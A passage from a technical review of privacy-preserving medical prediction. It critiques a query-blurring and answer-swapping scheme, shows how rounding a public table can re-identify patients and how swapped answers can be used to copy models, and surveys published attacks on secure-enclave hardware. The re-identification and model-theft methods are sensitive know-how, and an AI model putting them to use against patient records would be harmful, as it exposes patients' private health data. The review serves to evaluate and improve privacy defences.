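where x is the patient's true traits, x′ the blurred ones, and the bars denote distance. A low CO is good.

For one evenly spread trait, the distance from a value to the midpoint of its interval can be anything from 0 to half an interval, or (b − a)/2^(k+1). The share of values within 2μ of the midpoint is therefore at most μ · 2^(k+2)/(b − a). With a range of 1, k = 4 and μ = 0.001, this gives 0.001 × 64 = 6.4%. The simulation measured 6.37%.

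The agreement confirms the formula, but the attacker is unrealistically strict. If the permitted weights run from 40 to 120 kg, a μ of 0.001 is 80 grams. A person's weight changes by more than that over a morning, so this attacker would usually miss the patient even without blurring. An attacker can choose a larger μ, and once it exceeds 1/64 of the range, or 1.25 kg, the CO is 100%. The argument above then no longer shows that anyone is protected, though the attacker may not identify everyone.

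The doctors' measure is a record linkage rate (RL). It compares the number that the platform receives under a doctor's name, b, with all the original contributions. If the doctor's own contribution, a, satisfies

|b − a| ≤ distance from b to the second-closest original,

the answer counts as linked. The RL is the share of linked answers, and again lower is better. In the example, the platform receives 8 for A. The closest originals are 8 and then 7 and 9, so A's own 10 doesn't count as linked. If A had swapped with B, the platform would have received 9, and A's 10 would have tied for second-closest.

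A lower bound of 2 or more therefore rules out a link for every swapped answer, apart from ties. Otherwise, the measure counts only answers that had no swap partner and stayed in place. It shows that the program made its swaps, but not how hard they are to undo.

### An accuracy theorem that leaves the blurring depth open

Lin and colleagues prove that the system's error shrinks about as fast, as the number of records grows, as that of the best method with all the records in one place. If n is the total number of records and d the number of traits, then

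C₁ · n^(−2r/(2r+d)) ≤ worst-case squared error ≤ C₂ · n^(−2r/(2r+d)) · (log n)^(2r).

The constants C₁ and C₂ don't depend on the number of records. The parameter r, which lies between 0 and 1, describes how smoothly outcomes vary between patients. The logarithm disappears for three of the five prediction methods covered.

The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- Every doctor predicts by taking a weighted average of the outcomes of similar past patients.
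- Similar patients have similar outcomes. The true outcomes f satisfy |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ c₀ · ‖x − x′‖^r for some constant c₀.
- The density of patients stays between two positive limits, so no kind of patient is extremely rare.
- The doctors have comparable numbers of records, and at least one gives an answer that isn't close to zero.
- The lower bound for swapping is at least 2.
- The blurring depth k is at least log₂ n/(4r + 2d) − 1.

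Doctors must also be stricter about which past patients count as similar. Combining many doctors' averages cancels random variation, but it can't correct the error from including dissimilar patients. With r = 1, five traits scaled from 0 to 1, and constants ignored, a doctor with 500 records working alone would use patients within a distance of 0.41. In a group with 10,000 records in total, that distance should shrink to 0.27. Software can make this adjustment, but a doctor who relies on judgement probably couldn't. This weakens the system's main advantage over encryption, which is that doctors can use any method.

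Lin and colleagues advise patients to choose the smallest k that satisfies the condition. With 10,000 records, r = 1 and d = 5, the minimum is 13.29/14 − 1, or about −0.05, so even a depth of zero, which gives every patient the same age, would satisfy it. The proof seems to need log₂ n/(2r + d) − 1 instead, which gives 0.9. The smallest depth would then be 1, and everyone aged 20 to 100 would be given an age of either 40 or 80. Even this formula doesn't require a depth of 4 until there are more than 268 million records.

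There is no contradiction here, because the theorem describes how the error shrinks, while the error's size depends on unknown constants. A patient therefore can't use the theorem to work out how much blurring is safe for the prediction. Lin and colleagues chose k = 4 because greater depths hardly improved accuracy in their experiments.

### Twenty simulated doctors

The main simulation divides 10,000 artificial records among 20 doctors. Each record has five traits between 0 and 1 and an outcome that averages about a third. One doctor has 1,322 records, and the others have 400 to 500 each. In the attack, the platform sends the doctor with the most records 1,322 invented queries, trains a copy of the doctor's model on the answers, and uses the copy in the doctor's place. The table gives the average squared error for 1,000 test patients, multiplied by 1,000.

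| Protection | No attack | Doctor replaced by a copy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Blurring only | 0.79 | – |
| Swapping only, bounds 3 and 8 | 0.77 | 9.59 |
| Blurring and swapping, bounds 2 and 10 | 0.79 | 2.08 |
| Blurring and swapping, bounds 3 and 8 | 0.79 | 2.36 |
| Blurring and multiplicative noise | 18.4 | 21.7 |
| Blurring and Laplace noise, ε = 1 | 86.9 | 18.7 |

Without protection, a stolen copy's error is only 7% higher than that of the honest prediction, so patients would hardly notice the difference. With blurring and swapping, the honest prediction is almost as accurate as before, but the copy's error is three times as high. Adding noise to the doctors' answers makes the honest prediction far less accurate. Under Laplace noise, the copy is more accurate than the honest prediction, because training on many noisy answers averages out much of the noise.

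For blurring without swapping, Lin and colleagues report 0.0007873 as the error under attack, but their other results show that this is the error without an attack, so the real attack result is missing. The 9.59 entry is also odd, because the other two pairs of bounds they tried gave about 2.1 on unblurred queries.

The loss from blurring may be small because they blurred only one trait. A CO of 6.37% fits a single blurred trait. If they had blurred all five and measured the distance across them, fewer than one patient in a million would have stayed within 0.002 of their true position. The increase in error also fits a single blurred trait. For the test function, rounding one trait should add about 0.000017 to the squared error, and the measured increase was 0.000015. At that rate, blurring all five traits would raise the error by about 10% instead of 2%, which might still be acceptable.

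In a further test, every doctor used a regression tree, a method the theorem does not cover, and the error changed by only 0.33%.

### Warfarin doses with and without protection

Lin and colleagues also used 5,700 real records of patients taking warfarin, from the same international project that supplied the data for the genotype attack in the previous section. They divided the records among ten simulated doctors, who predicted the weekly dose from age, height, weight, race and other medication. They left out genetic data, although genes strongly affect the dose.

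Patients who need unusual doses are the most important to identify. The test set had 161 patients who needed 21 mg a week or less and 60 who needed at least 49 mg.

| | No protection | Blurring and swapping | Noise on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-dose patients identified, of 161 | 38 | 38 | 34 |
| High-dose patients identified, of 60 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

The protection did not change the results, with a CO of 3.82% and an RL of 3.73%. Noise gave better results in the high-dose group only because it raised the predictions.

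But the unprotected system missed 123 of the 161 low-dose patients and 57 of the 60 high-dose patients. Blurring can't spoil information that the model doesn't use, so a model that found most of these patients would be a harder test of the blurring. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the predictions are generally inaccurate and attribute this to missing information, including the genes. They also compare only doses, whereas Fredrikson and colleagues, in their warfarin study, simulated what the altered doses would do to patients.

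Accuracy can easily survive blurring when a feature, such as race, has only a few values. Suppose a platform codes four racial groups as 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. With 16 intervals, these become 0.03, 0.34, 0.66 and 0.97. Every code has moved by more than 0.002, so the CO is zero, yet both the doctor and an attacker can still tell the groups apart. The same happens to ages recorded in ten-year bands.

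### Rounding the public table

The simplest way to get round the blurring is to apply the same rule to the public table. Because the intervals are fixed in advance, an attacker can replace every age and weight in the table with the midpoint of its interval and look for rows that match the blurred query. Lin and colleagues didn't test this attack. For example, suppose the patient is 63 and weighs 84 kg, the ranges are 20 to 100 years and 40 to 120 kg, and k is 4. The blurred query is then 62.5 years and 82.5 kg.

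| Person in the public table | Age and weight | After rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 63, 84 kg | 62.5, 82.5 kg |
| Beth | 66, 82 kg | 67.5, 82.5 kg |
| Carla | 61, 88 kg | 62.5, 87.5 kg |
| Dora | 58, 83 kg | 57.5, 82.5 kg |

Blurring has moved Anna's data by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, ten times the distance that counts as safe when μ is 0.001. The published measure therefore classes her as immune, but in practice she is identified because she is the only person who fits.

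The attacker doesn't need a perfect table either. If the table is out of date because Anna has gained two kilos, the attacker can search the neighbouring intervals too. *Anonymization* (Gadotti, Rocher and colleagues, 2024) describes a class of such "robust" matching attacks, which tolerate errors and differences between two sources.

How often this succeeds depends on how many people share a blurred query. Dividing age, weight and height into sixteen intervals each gives 4,096 combinations. In a town of 100,000 adults, an average of 24 people would share each combination, or 12 if the query also gives the patient's sex. Adding a fourth trait blurred the same way would then bring the average below one. People cluster around the middle values, so a typical patient shares a query with more people than these averages suggest, and an unusual patient with far fewer.

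*Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026) proposes a test closer to this problem. A simulated attacker uses language models to pick clues out of a clinical summary and rank the people who might fit. The audit produces a shortlist that contains the real patient with a chosen level of confidence, and the hospital withholds or further edits the document if the shortlist is too short. The privacy commissioner of Ontario has used a re-identification risk threshold of 0.09, or about 11 equally likely people. A platform could similarly check its intervals against census figures and widen them until enough people fit. The rule of Lin and colleagues uses only one patient's data at a time, so it is fast but can't show whether anyone else resembles the patient.

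In *Quantifying the effects of pseudonymisation on epidemiological research reliability*, Cohen, Jacob and colleagues (2026) simulated an attack on the records of 1.9 million patients of the Paris public hospitals. The attacker knew the blurring rule and a patient's sex, date of birth, hospitals and dates of stay, and any date of death. When the records were unaltered, these details singled out 94% of patients. Shifting all of a patient's dates by the same random amount helped little, but shifting the date of birth or the hospital stays separately reduced the share two- to fourfold, depending on the size of the shifts. Small changes to several details protected patients better than one large change.

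Cohen and colleagues also tried deleting every patient who had fewer than four look-alikes. This removed more than 99% of the unblurred records and typically 88% of the blurred ones. Dates of hospital stays are more distinctive than age and weight, so the platform's patients are probably safer than these figures suggest. But the patients over 90 were easier to single out than the rest, as anyone with an unusual age or weight would be on the platform.

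Exact confidential values can also help an attacker identify the patient. A colleague who has seen the patient's laboratory report can search the platform's queries for the same blood value, even if the age is blurred. Gadotti and colleagues warn that this type of protection often fails if the attacker knows just one trait that the designers treated as private.

Blurred queries can also reveal more in combination than they do separately. *(ℓ,δ)-Diversity* (2025) shows that when two hospitals group the same patient's traits independently, combining their releases can greatly weaken the protection. Suppose Anna also consults a platform that divides ages from 0 to 100 into 16 equal intervals, which places her between 62.5 and 68.75. Together with the 60 to 65 interval from the other platform, this narrows her age to between 62.5 and 65, a range half as wide. Using one platform for years has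 a similar effect, because the month in which her blurred age jumps from 62.5 to 67.5 is the month she turns 65.

None of this makes identification likely for every patient. *Proposal of a procedure to stratify the reidentification risk of medical data* found so few described attempts to re-identify patients that it also had to draw on other fields. *Guidelines for sharing individual level patient data* considers an insurer that looks in a published table and finds a woman born in 1963 with a certain blood sugar value. The insurer still doesn't know whether she is a customer or, if she is, which one. Blurring is an easy precaution against a doctor who is merely curious, but a CO of 6% doesn't mean that 94% of patients are safe from someone who tries to identify them.

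Gadotti and colleagues say that a trade-off between privacy and usefulness "always exists". Lin and colleagues write that they don't contradict the usual trade-off, because they consider only selected attacks and measure usefulness only by prediction accuracy. That is a fair answer to the complaint that their system lacks differential privacy, but it doesn't address the rounding attack. The rounding attack adds one step to the attack they selected, which links a query to a public table.

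### Copying the doctors in spite of the swaps

The swaps have a similar weakness in the simulation, because the targeted doctor has about three times as many records as anyone else. Suppose all 20 doctors predict 30. The target's share is 0.1322, so the target contributes about 4, while a doctor with 450 records contributes 1.35. After the swap, the 4 arrives under another doctor's name, but only the target could have sent it. The platform assigned the shares, so it can divide the contribution by 0.1322 and recover the 30. This fails only if the target's prediction is less than about 40% of the highest prediction from the others.

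The simulated attacker seems to have used whatever answers arrived under the target's name. A copy trained on those answers would contribute about a third of what it should, which may explain much of the tripled error. If so, the experiment mainly shows how poorly a careless attacker would do.

Doctors of equal standing are harder to tell apart, but the bounds still reveal information. With bounds of 3 and 8, the platform knows that a doctor's real answer is usually three to eight ranks from the one it received. Nin, Herranz and Torra (2008), in *Rethinking rank swapping to decrease disclosure risk*, built a matching method for rank-swapped data that found more correct links than the standard methods, so the standard measures had understated the risk. *Record Re-Identification of Swapped Numerical Microdata* (2017) reconstructed the swapping process and found that swapped data can be vulnerable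 even to someone who knows a single record. Both studies concern tables of records, but a platform builds up such a table when it sends thousands of queries.

Lin and colleagues prove a limit on the platform's success. With bounds of 3 and 8, the chance that a doctor's answer stays in place is at most one in six, so the chance that all N answers do is at most 1/6^N, but a thief doesn't need every answer. They also conclude that no doctor is vulnerable, because an RL of 1.68% for 20 doctors comes to less than one linked answer, but that figure is 0.34 per query, or about one linked answer every three queries.

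A platform that can create fake patients could also create fake doctors. If it controls 19 of the 20 doctor accounts, it can subtract their contributions from the total to find the remaining doctor's, as two of the three hospitals could with their case counts. Requiring every doctor's consent doesn't prevent this, because the platform can consent on behalf of the 19 fake doctors.

The unchanged sum is a bigger problem than the swaps because it gives the platform an accurate joint answer to every query, real or invented. The platform can train a copy of the combined model on those answers and then do without all 20 doctors, even if it never learns which doctor gave which answer. The experiment measured only the theft of one doctor's model.

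Stealing a single doctor's model may not be worthwhile. Dropping that doctor would leave 8,678 records. If the error follows the rate in the theorem, it would rise by about 4%, less than the 7% rise from replacing the doctor with a successful copy. On a platform with many similar doctors, each has little bargaining power whether or not a model is stolen.

Secure aggregation would hide more than swapping does, because the platform would see only the sum of the doctors' answers, whereas swapping shows it every individual answer under the wrong name. Before sending an answer, each doctor could check whether it is too close to zero to count. The platform could still copy the combined model, but it could no longer use a doctor's record count to work out which answer was theirs.

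### Who has to wait

Lin and colleagues say their method has an advantage over other ways of blurring a query because it replies immediately. They adjusted each method to give a similar CO.

| Method | CO | Typical prediction error | Longest wait, as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoints | 6.37% | 0.02806 | None |
| Averaging groups of similar patients | 6.55% | 0.02807 | 999 more patients |
| Tree-based grouping | 6.84% | 0.03534 | 999 more patients |
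| Multiplicative noise | 6.51% | 0.03202 | 999 more patients |
| Laplace noise | 6.40% | 0.02876 | 999 more patients |

Methods that group patients do require the wait. Adding noise required it only because the experiment based the amount of noise on the variance or the largest value among all 1,000 patients. A platform could instead base the amount on the permitted range, which it already needs for the midpoints, and add noise to each query as it arrives. Gadotti and colleagues list this as an established approach, the "local model". The remaining advantage over Laplace noise is a 2.4% smaller error.

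An equal CO also doesn't mean equal protection. An attacker can round a table to the same midpoints but can't reproduce someone else's random noise. The noise in this comparison was very weak, though, since a CO of 6.4% for one trait requires a noise scale of only about 0.03, or an epsilon of about 33. Differential privacy provides almost no guarantee at that level, and the midpoints match it only on CO, which doesn't account for rounding.

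Waiting for the doctors may take longer. All of them have to take part in the decryption, so one who is asleep or with another patient delays the answer. If each of 20 doctors is available 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 20 are available only 36% of the time. The platform could ask only those who are online, but the swaps are easier to undo in a smaller group.

Ranking the answers without showing them to anyone also requires either a trusted operator or secure comparisons, which are the slow step in the encrypted X-ray systems. Lin and colleagues reject encryption partly because of the computation it requires, but they don't say how long their own closed program would take.

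For future work, they suggest that platforms identify and exclude doctors who are often dishonest or wrong. The swaps make this difficult because the platform can't tell which doctor gave each answer.

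## Running the model inside secure hardware at the hospital

A trusted execution environment runs an ordinary, unencrypted model on readable patient data while hiding both from the people who operate the machine. This avoids the slow arithmetic of homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation. But this secrecy depends on the processor working as its maker intended, and in 2025 and 2026 researchers defeated the protection on several types of server processor.

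EscrowAI is a commercial platform built on such hardware. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) began the work in 2020 with Microsoft, Intel and the security company Fortanix, according to UCSF's *Fostering health AI development with confidential computing*. UCSF later spun the work out as a company, BeeKeeperAI.

### One job on EscrowAI

Suppose a company wants to know how well its heart failure model works on the patients of North, one of the three hospitals in the earlier examples. Microsoft's *BeeKeeperAI delivers the secure future of AI development with Azure Confidential Ledger* (2023) and BeeKeeperAI's *Innovate Freely, Protect Relentlessly* (2025) describe the procedure:

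1. The company sends North a specification of the data it needs. If North agrees, it prepares the records, encrypts them and stores them in its own account on Azure, Microsoft's cloud.
2. The company encrypts its model and uploads it to EscrowAI, which packages it and sends it to North's account.
3. EscrowAI creates a trusted execution environment in that account, and the hardware supplies signed evidence of the software it has started.
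4. If the evidence is in order, the model and the records enter the environment, which decrypts them and runs the model.
5. The model produces a report on its own performance and the general characteristics of the patients.
6. EscrowAI checks that the report contains only what both sides approved, and sends it to the company. It then destroys the environment.

The records never leave North's account, but the account is on rented machines in Microsoft's data centres, so neither the records nor the model is physically at the hospital.

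EscrowAI also records which version of the model ran on which dataset, in a ledger designed to prevent later changes. This helps with a problem the encrypted X-ray tests left open, that a company could test one version of its model and sell another. A BeeKeeperAI vice president says the company can also prove "with absolute certainty" that a developer had never seen the test data before the final run. The ledger can't prove that, because it covers only activity on the platform, and the developer might have obtained the same records elsewhere.

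### Encrypted memory and a signed fingerprint

A computer normally keeps the data it is working on unencrypted in memory, where an administrator can read it. In a trusted execution environment, the processor encrypts data before storing it in memory and decrypts it only for a calculation, according to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*.

BeeKeeperAI's *EscrowAI v1.5.1 System Capabilities* (2024) lists two kinds of hardware. Intel's SGX protects a region of one program's memory. AMD's SEV-SNP protects a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a real server with others. According to *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (2026), a small security processor on the AMD chip gives each virtual machine its own memory key. The cloud operator uses software called a hypervisor to start, stop and move the virtual machines, but the hypervisor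 is not supposed to be able to read their contents.

North also needs attestation, because memory encryption doesn't show which program will receive its records. When a virtual machine starts, the security processor calculates a fingerprint of the software in it, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software. The processor then uses a key certified by AMD to sign a report containing the fingerprint and the chip's firmware version. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes how the customer checks the signature and the certificate before handing over any decryption keys. If someone at the data centre had started a program that copies patient records, the fingerprint would be different and the records would stay encrypted.

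The fingerprint identifies the software but not the machine's location. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on a widely used way of connecting to such machines. An attacker could show the customer valid evidence from a genuine server while diverting the connection to a compromised one. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection, and none prevented the attack.

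### Whom each side has to trust

North and the company both have to trust the chip maker, because its hardware enforces the separation and its certificates are their evidence that it does. They also depend on Microsoft to install firmware updates and keep intruders away from the servers. BeeKeeperAI says it never takes possession of the data or the model, but its software packages the model, creates the environment and checks the report, so a serious mistake in that software could expose either one.

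North also has to consider whether the developer is honest. It can't read the company's model, so a matching fingerprint shows only that the expected program ran. A dishonest developer could have written that program to hide patient data in the report. For example, an AUROC of 0.8716384 could be a real result of 0.871 followed by a patient's age (63) and weight in kilograms (84). BeeKeeperAI's *Rethinking Data Access* (2022) states that the hospital approves the report before it leaves, but a reviewer would have no reason to suspect the last four digits. Rounding every result to three decimals would remove them.

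How well the company's model is protected from the hospital depends on where the hardware is. In Azure, North administers its own account but doesn't control Microsoft's hypervisor and can't open the server. However, *BeeKeeperAI*, a page from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which certifies the platform, also mentions an on-premise version. If the hospital owns the server, the company has to rely on the chip to keep the model secret from the hospital.

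Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. In CHAI, the hospital is responsible for confirming that its data meet the specification, because the developer never sees them. If North recorded weights in pounds but the model used kilograms, the developer would see a poor result without an obvious cause. The summary of the patients might reveal the error, since an average weight of 180 kg would look odd.

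### Heart failure, rare disease and cancer trials

Most published accounts of the platform's use come from the companies involved. Microsoft describes a demonstration in June 2021 in which the platform sent models to two data holders' environments and validated them on patient records. In October 2022, BeeKeeperAI announced that scientists from Novartis and UCSF had used the platform to train and validate a model that predicts a rare childhood condition. In an index of the company's work, Blum, its founding chief executive, describes the project as the first use of this kind of hardware to run an algorithm on protected health records without anyone seeing them.

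In May 2025, BeeKeeperAI announced that the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York and Morehouse School of Medicine in Atlanta would use EscrowAI to test heart failure models. The datasets were to include clinical, demographic and social information, mainly from institutions that serve people with few resources. The announcement calls this the first operational deployment certified under CHAI's process, but it does not report any model's accuracy. CHAI describes the two schools as still using EscrowAI to establish the dataset. Healthcare Innovation's *Morehouse, Mount Sinai Turn to Collaboration Platform for Rapid AI Development* (2025) repeats the company's account without adding test results. All three sources disclose that Mount Sinai's medical school is an investor in BeeKeeperAI, so its choice of EscrowAI is weak evidence that the platform is better than its competitors.

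A 2026 deployment comes closer to patient care. Massive Bio, which matches cancer patients to clinical trials, runs its software through EscrowAI on the records of a healthcare provider in the Atlanta region. The software compares each record with trials' entry criteria and writes a report that helps the provider find candidates. The announcement leaves out the provider's name, the number of patients screened, the number who joined a trial, and how long the screening took.

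BeeKeeperAI's main promise is faster approval. It claimed a 50–60% reduction in contracting and approval times in its 2022 sheet, and 60–70% for hospitals in its 2025 sheet. Neither sheet cites a study, and the Munich and Rome project would have needed most of its paperwork with any technology. BeeKeeperAI says the technical setup in a hospital's Azure account typically takes a few hours, which suggests that contracts still take longer.

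### From stored records to a waiting patient

Testing a model on last year's patients differs from using it on today's, even if the hardware is the same.

| | Validation on stored records | Live prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Patient data | Only the hospital can read them | Only the hospital can read them |
| Model | Only the developer can read it | Only the developer can read it |
| Output | The developer gets an approved report | The doctor would get a prediction |
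| Environment | Exists for one job | Would have to be ready whenever a doctor asks |
| Copying the model through its answers | The hospital gets no answers to copy from | Possible, as with any prediction service |

CHAI's certification covers testing and validation. The 2025 sheet says the process is "repeated for training and deployment", but in the procedure it describes, only the developer receives the output. A live service would need to send the output to the provider. Massive Bio's reports go to the provider, but finding trial candidates is less urgent than deciding whether someone needs a ventilator.

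For live prediction, secure hardware has an advantage over encryption because the program inside can read the queries. It could count them, reject those that describe impossible patients, and stop a long series of nearly identical ones, without showing the developer any patient's data. A server that handles only encrypted queries can't easily do this.

Predictions should also be much faster, although neither the 2024 capabilities sheet nor the heart failure announcement gives a time per prediction. The encrypted network in the CrypTFlow2 study was 3,000 times slower than an ordinary one. A slowdown that large is implausible on secure hardware, because the processor does the same calculations as usual and mainly adds the work of encrypting and decrypting memory. Even if this extra work doubled the ordinary network's time of 0.3 seconds per X-ray, the doctor would wait only 0.6 seconds.

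Starting the environment, checking its evidence and loading the model take extra time. A hospital could do this once and leave the environment running, but that would give an attacker more time than a single validation job does. A large model may also need a graphics processor, but the two options in the 2024 sheet are built around Intel and AMD CPUs.

### Attacks that need a visit to the server

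Part of the weakness comes from extending the protection to enough memory for real workloads. Earlier versions of SGX, on personal computers, protected at most 512 megabytes, enough for about 1,700 of the X-ray files in the CrypTFlow2 study. Server versions protect up to a terabyte. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that chip makers made this increase possible by simplifying the memory encryption. The same data at the same place in memory now always produce the same encrypted value, which *TEE Anchor* (2026) identifies as a root cause of two attacks published in 2025.

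If a program writes "high risk" or "low risk" to the same memory location for every patient, and nothing stored beside it changes, someone watching the encrypted memory sees one of two scrambled values for each patient. Once they learn one patient's result, they can work out everyone else's.

Chuang and colleagues used this regularity to steal the keys behind Intel's attestation, using a device costing less than $1,000 placed between the memory and the rest of the server. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, notes that the attacker must also have taken over the operating system, and that the attack takes three minutes. With a stolen key, an attacker can make an unprotected computer pass as a protected one. If North accepted the false attestation, the attacker could read the records it sent.

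In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) described an attack that uses a device built from $159 worth of parts. The device stops new data from reaching the memory, so the processor reads old data as if they were current. The encryption doesn't reveal this because the old data still decrypt correctly. *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that on Intel's newer TDX system, the researchers could read a protected machine's memory in the default mode and forge evidence about a machine of their own. EscrowAI's 2024 sheet doesn't list TDX, but the device also works against SEV-SNP and the server version of SGX.

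Intel and AMD both consider physical attacks outside the scope of their products' protections, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*. AMD plans no mitigation for TEE.fail, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel has indicated that an update can't change the memory encryption in existing processors. AMD has sometimes issued fixes for physical attacks anyway, including one in December 2025 for a different attack, described in its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*.

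For a hospital using Azure, the manufacturers' position is partly reasonable, since a stranger can't easily reach a server in a guarded data centre. But the cloud provider's technicians can, and vendors promote this technology as protection from the provider itself. De Meulemeester and colleagues also mention tampering during delivery and access compelled by law enforcement. Chuang and colleagues write that users still "must ensure they trust their cloud". They report that some services now check that a machine is in a secure data centre or accept only listed processors.

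### Attacks through software

Shen and Qin attacked the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP without physical access to the server, using only control of its software and firmware. AMD had designed these chips so that a flaw in old firmware could not be used to forge evidence about new firmware. In simplified form, the chip derives a signing secret for each firmware version by passing one root secret repeatedly through a function that nobody can reverse. Version 10 gets the result after 245 passes and version 11 the result after 244. Anyone who steals version 11's secret can calculate version 10's with one more pass, but can't use version 10's secret to calculate version 11's.

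Shen and Qin used a flaw in old firmware to extract the root secret, which let them forge evidence for every firmware version. AMD replied that no action was necessary because the attack depends on a flaw it had already disclosed. This is unconvincing, since the chain of secrets was supposed to keep old flaws from mattering.

Two further attacks on AMD processors appeared in November 2026. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that both need control of the hypervisor. *SKYFALL* exploits data left in the processor's cache, and its developers recovered a disk encryption key from a test machine they had altered to make this easier. *Mior* (2026) interferes with the chip's security checks during start-up. It also needs control of the server's start-up software (the BIOS) and of a device such as a graphics card. It worked in all 1,000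 attempts on the one processor tested.

| Attack | Access required | What the researchers achieved | Manufacturer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | Physical access and control of the operating system | Stole attestation keys on Intel and signing keys from a protected AMD machine | Intel and AMD: out of scope |
| Shen and Qin | Control of software and firmware | Forged evidence on first-generation SEV-SNP chips | AMD: no action needed on the theft of the root secret |
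| DDRop | One physical visit and control of the server's software | Read memory and forged evidence on Intel TDX | Researchers informed Intel and AMD before publication |
| Skyfall | Control of the hypervisor | Read a protected AMD machine's data | AMD update dated 12 August, more planned for November |
| Mior | Control of the hypervisor and BIOS, plus a suitable device | Read and changed memory, and forged evidence, on AMD | AMD update dated 12 August, more planned for December |

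The researchers worked on test servers, not on EscrowAI. North couldn't carry out these attacks from its Azure account, but a Microsoft insider or someone who had broken into Microsoft's systems might. If the hospital owns the server, its own IT staff might have all the access they need. Some leaks through software also fall outside what AMD promises to prevent. AMD's *SNPeek* classes the demonstrated ways of learning about a protected machine from its observable behaviour as already known and out of scope.

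### A lower price and a different guarantee

CHAI says EscrowAI's price depends on the number of locations and the project's length in months, so another thousand records need not raise the licence fee. Under CrypTFlow2, every extra X-ray adds to computing and network traffic costs. Secure hardware also lets the developer run an existing model without replacing its non-linear steps with polynomials.

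A single break-in can expose more with secure hardware than with cryptography. In the two-party X-ray protocol, an attacker who breaks into the company's server gets the model but no readable X-rays, and one who breaks into the hospital gets the X-rays but not the model. A trusted execution environment holds both in readable form inside the processor, so one successful attack could expose the whole dataset and all the model's weights.

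For a hospital that already keeps readable records in Microsoft's cloud, this adds a modest risk, and the hardware still protects those records from the developer. The developer takes a bigger risk by sending its most valuable product to a machine in a customer's account. AMD can fix a flaw a few months after researchers report it, but the fix won't recover a model that someone has already copied.

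## How long encrypted prediction takes and which decisions can wait

Secure hardware hardly slows a prediction, but both sides have to trust the chip. Cryptography removes that need and is already quick for some medical tasks. In *Scalable privacy-preserving cancer type prediction with homomorphic encryption*, Sarkar, Chen and colleagues (2022) predicted a patient's cancer type from encrypted genetic data in 1.08 seconds on a 24-core workstation. Other encrypted predictions take minutes or hours, mostly because their models are more complicated.

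### Cancer type in one second

The data covered 2,713 patients with 11 types of cancer and more than two million mutations. A model with one input per mutation would be far too slow under encryption, so Sarkar and colleagues first shrank the data:

1. They scored each mutation by its likely damage and added up the scores for each gene. Keeping only the most often mutated genes left 18,606 values per patient.
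2. They added the copy number of 25,128 genes, because tumours often lose or duplicate genes. That made 43,734 values.
3. A statistical test picked out the 34,000 values most closely related to the type of cancer.

A hospital can prepare a new patient's values in this way on its own computer before encrypting them.

The model is a logistic regression, which calculates one weighted sum for each type of cancer. Turning the sums into probabilities is hard under encryption, but it never changes which sum is the largest. The server therefore skips that step and returns the 11 encrypted sums, which the hospital decrypts to find the largest. Logistic regression was also the best model tested, with an accuracy of 83.6% compared with 63.2% for a neural network. Its accuracy varied by cancer type, from 93% for liver cancer to 64% for cervical cancer.

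The rest of the speed comes from packing many numbers into each encrypted block. A block holds 8,192 numbers, so a patient's data fits in five blocks. The server multiplies a whole block by the matching weights in one operation, then sums the numbers inside the block by repeatedly adding a shifted copy of the block to itself. For example, shifting the four numbers 3, 5, 1 and 2 by two places gives 1, 2, 3 and 5, and adding the two sets gives 4, 7, 4 and 7. Shifting that result by one place and adding again gives the total, 11, in every position. A block of 8,192 numbers needs 13 such steps. The usual method fills each block with one value from each of thousands of patients, and it took 598 seconds even for a single patient.

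The patient's values stay hidden from the server and the model's weights from the hospital, but the hospital receives exact sums, so about 34,000 well-chosen queries would reveal the whole model. A group of 543 queries took 46.8 seconds, so 34,000 would take about 49 minutes.

### Computation, rounds and traffic

The wait for an encrypted answer has three parts:

wait ≈ C + R · d + 8B / w.

C is the computing time in seconds, R is the number of times the parties wait for each other's messages, d is the delay each time, B is the traffic in bytes, and w is the connection speed in bits per second.

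The encrypted X-ray that took 15 minutes needed 60 gigabytes (480 gigabits) of traffic. The researchers had a 3-gigabit-per-second connection, on which the transfer would take only 160 seconds, so most of the 15 minutes went on other things. At 1 gigabit per second, the transfer alone would take 8 minutes. At 100 megabits per second it would take 80 minutes, so for a clinic with an ordinary line, the transfer would be the main delay.

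Newer systems send less data. In *Agentic Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) needed to send 8.1 gigabytes to run ResNet-50, a common image network with 50 layers.

| System | Traffic per image | At 1 gigabit per second | At 100 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrypTFlow2, chest X-ray | 60 GB | 8 min | 80 min |
| Zhang, Liu and colleagues, ResNet-50 | 8.1 GB | 65 s | 11 min |
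| *ARIANN*, ResNet18 | 148 MB | 1.2 s | 12 s |
| *Gecko*, chest X-ray | 9.2 MB | 0.07 s | 0.7 s |

The *ARIANN* figure excludes the time to send the keys, which would add about two and a half minutes over the slower line unless they were sent beforehand.

Message rounds add the most time when the parties are far apart. In *ARIANN*, a network delay of 70 milliseconds added 4.2 seconds to a prediction, the equivalent of 60 such delays. A faster processor can't shorten these delays. Homomorphic encryption on its own needs only one round, because the server does all the work between receiving the query and returning the answer, but it requires more computing.

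Sarkar and colleagues didn't include network time in their 1.08 seconds. Their settings imply a query of roughly 5 megabytes, which would take less than half a second to send over a 100-megabit-per-second connection.

### Risk scores and small trees

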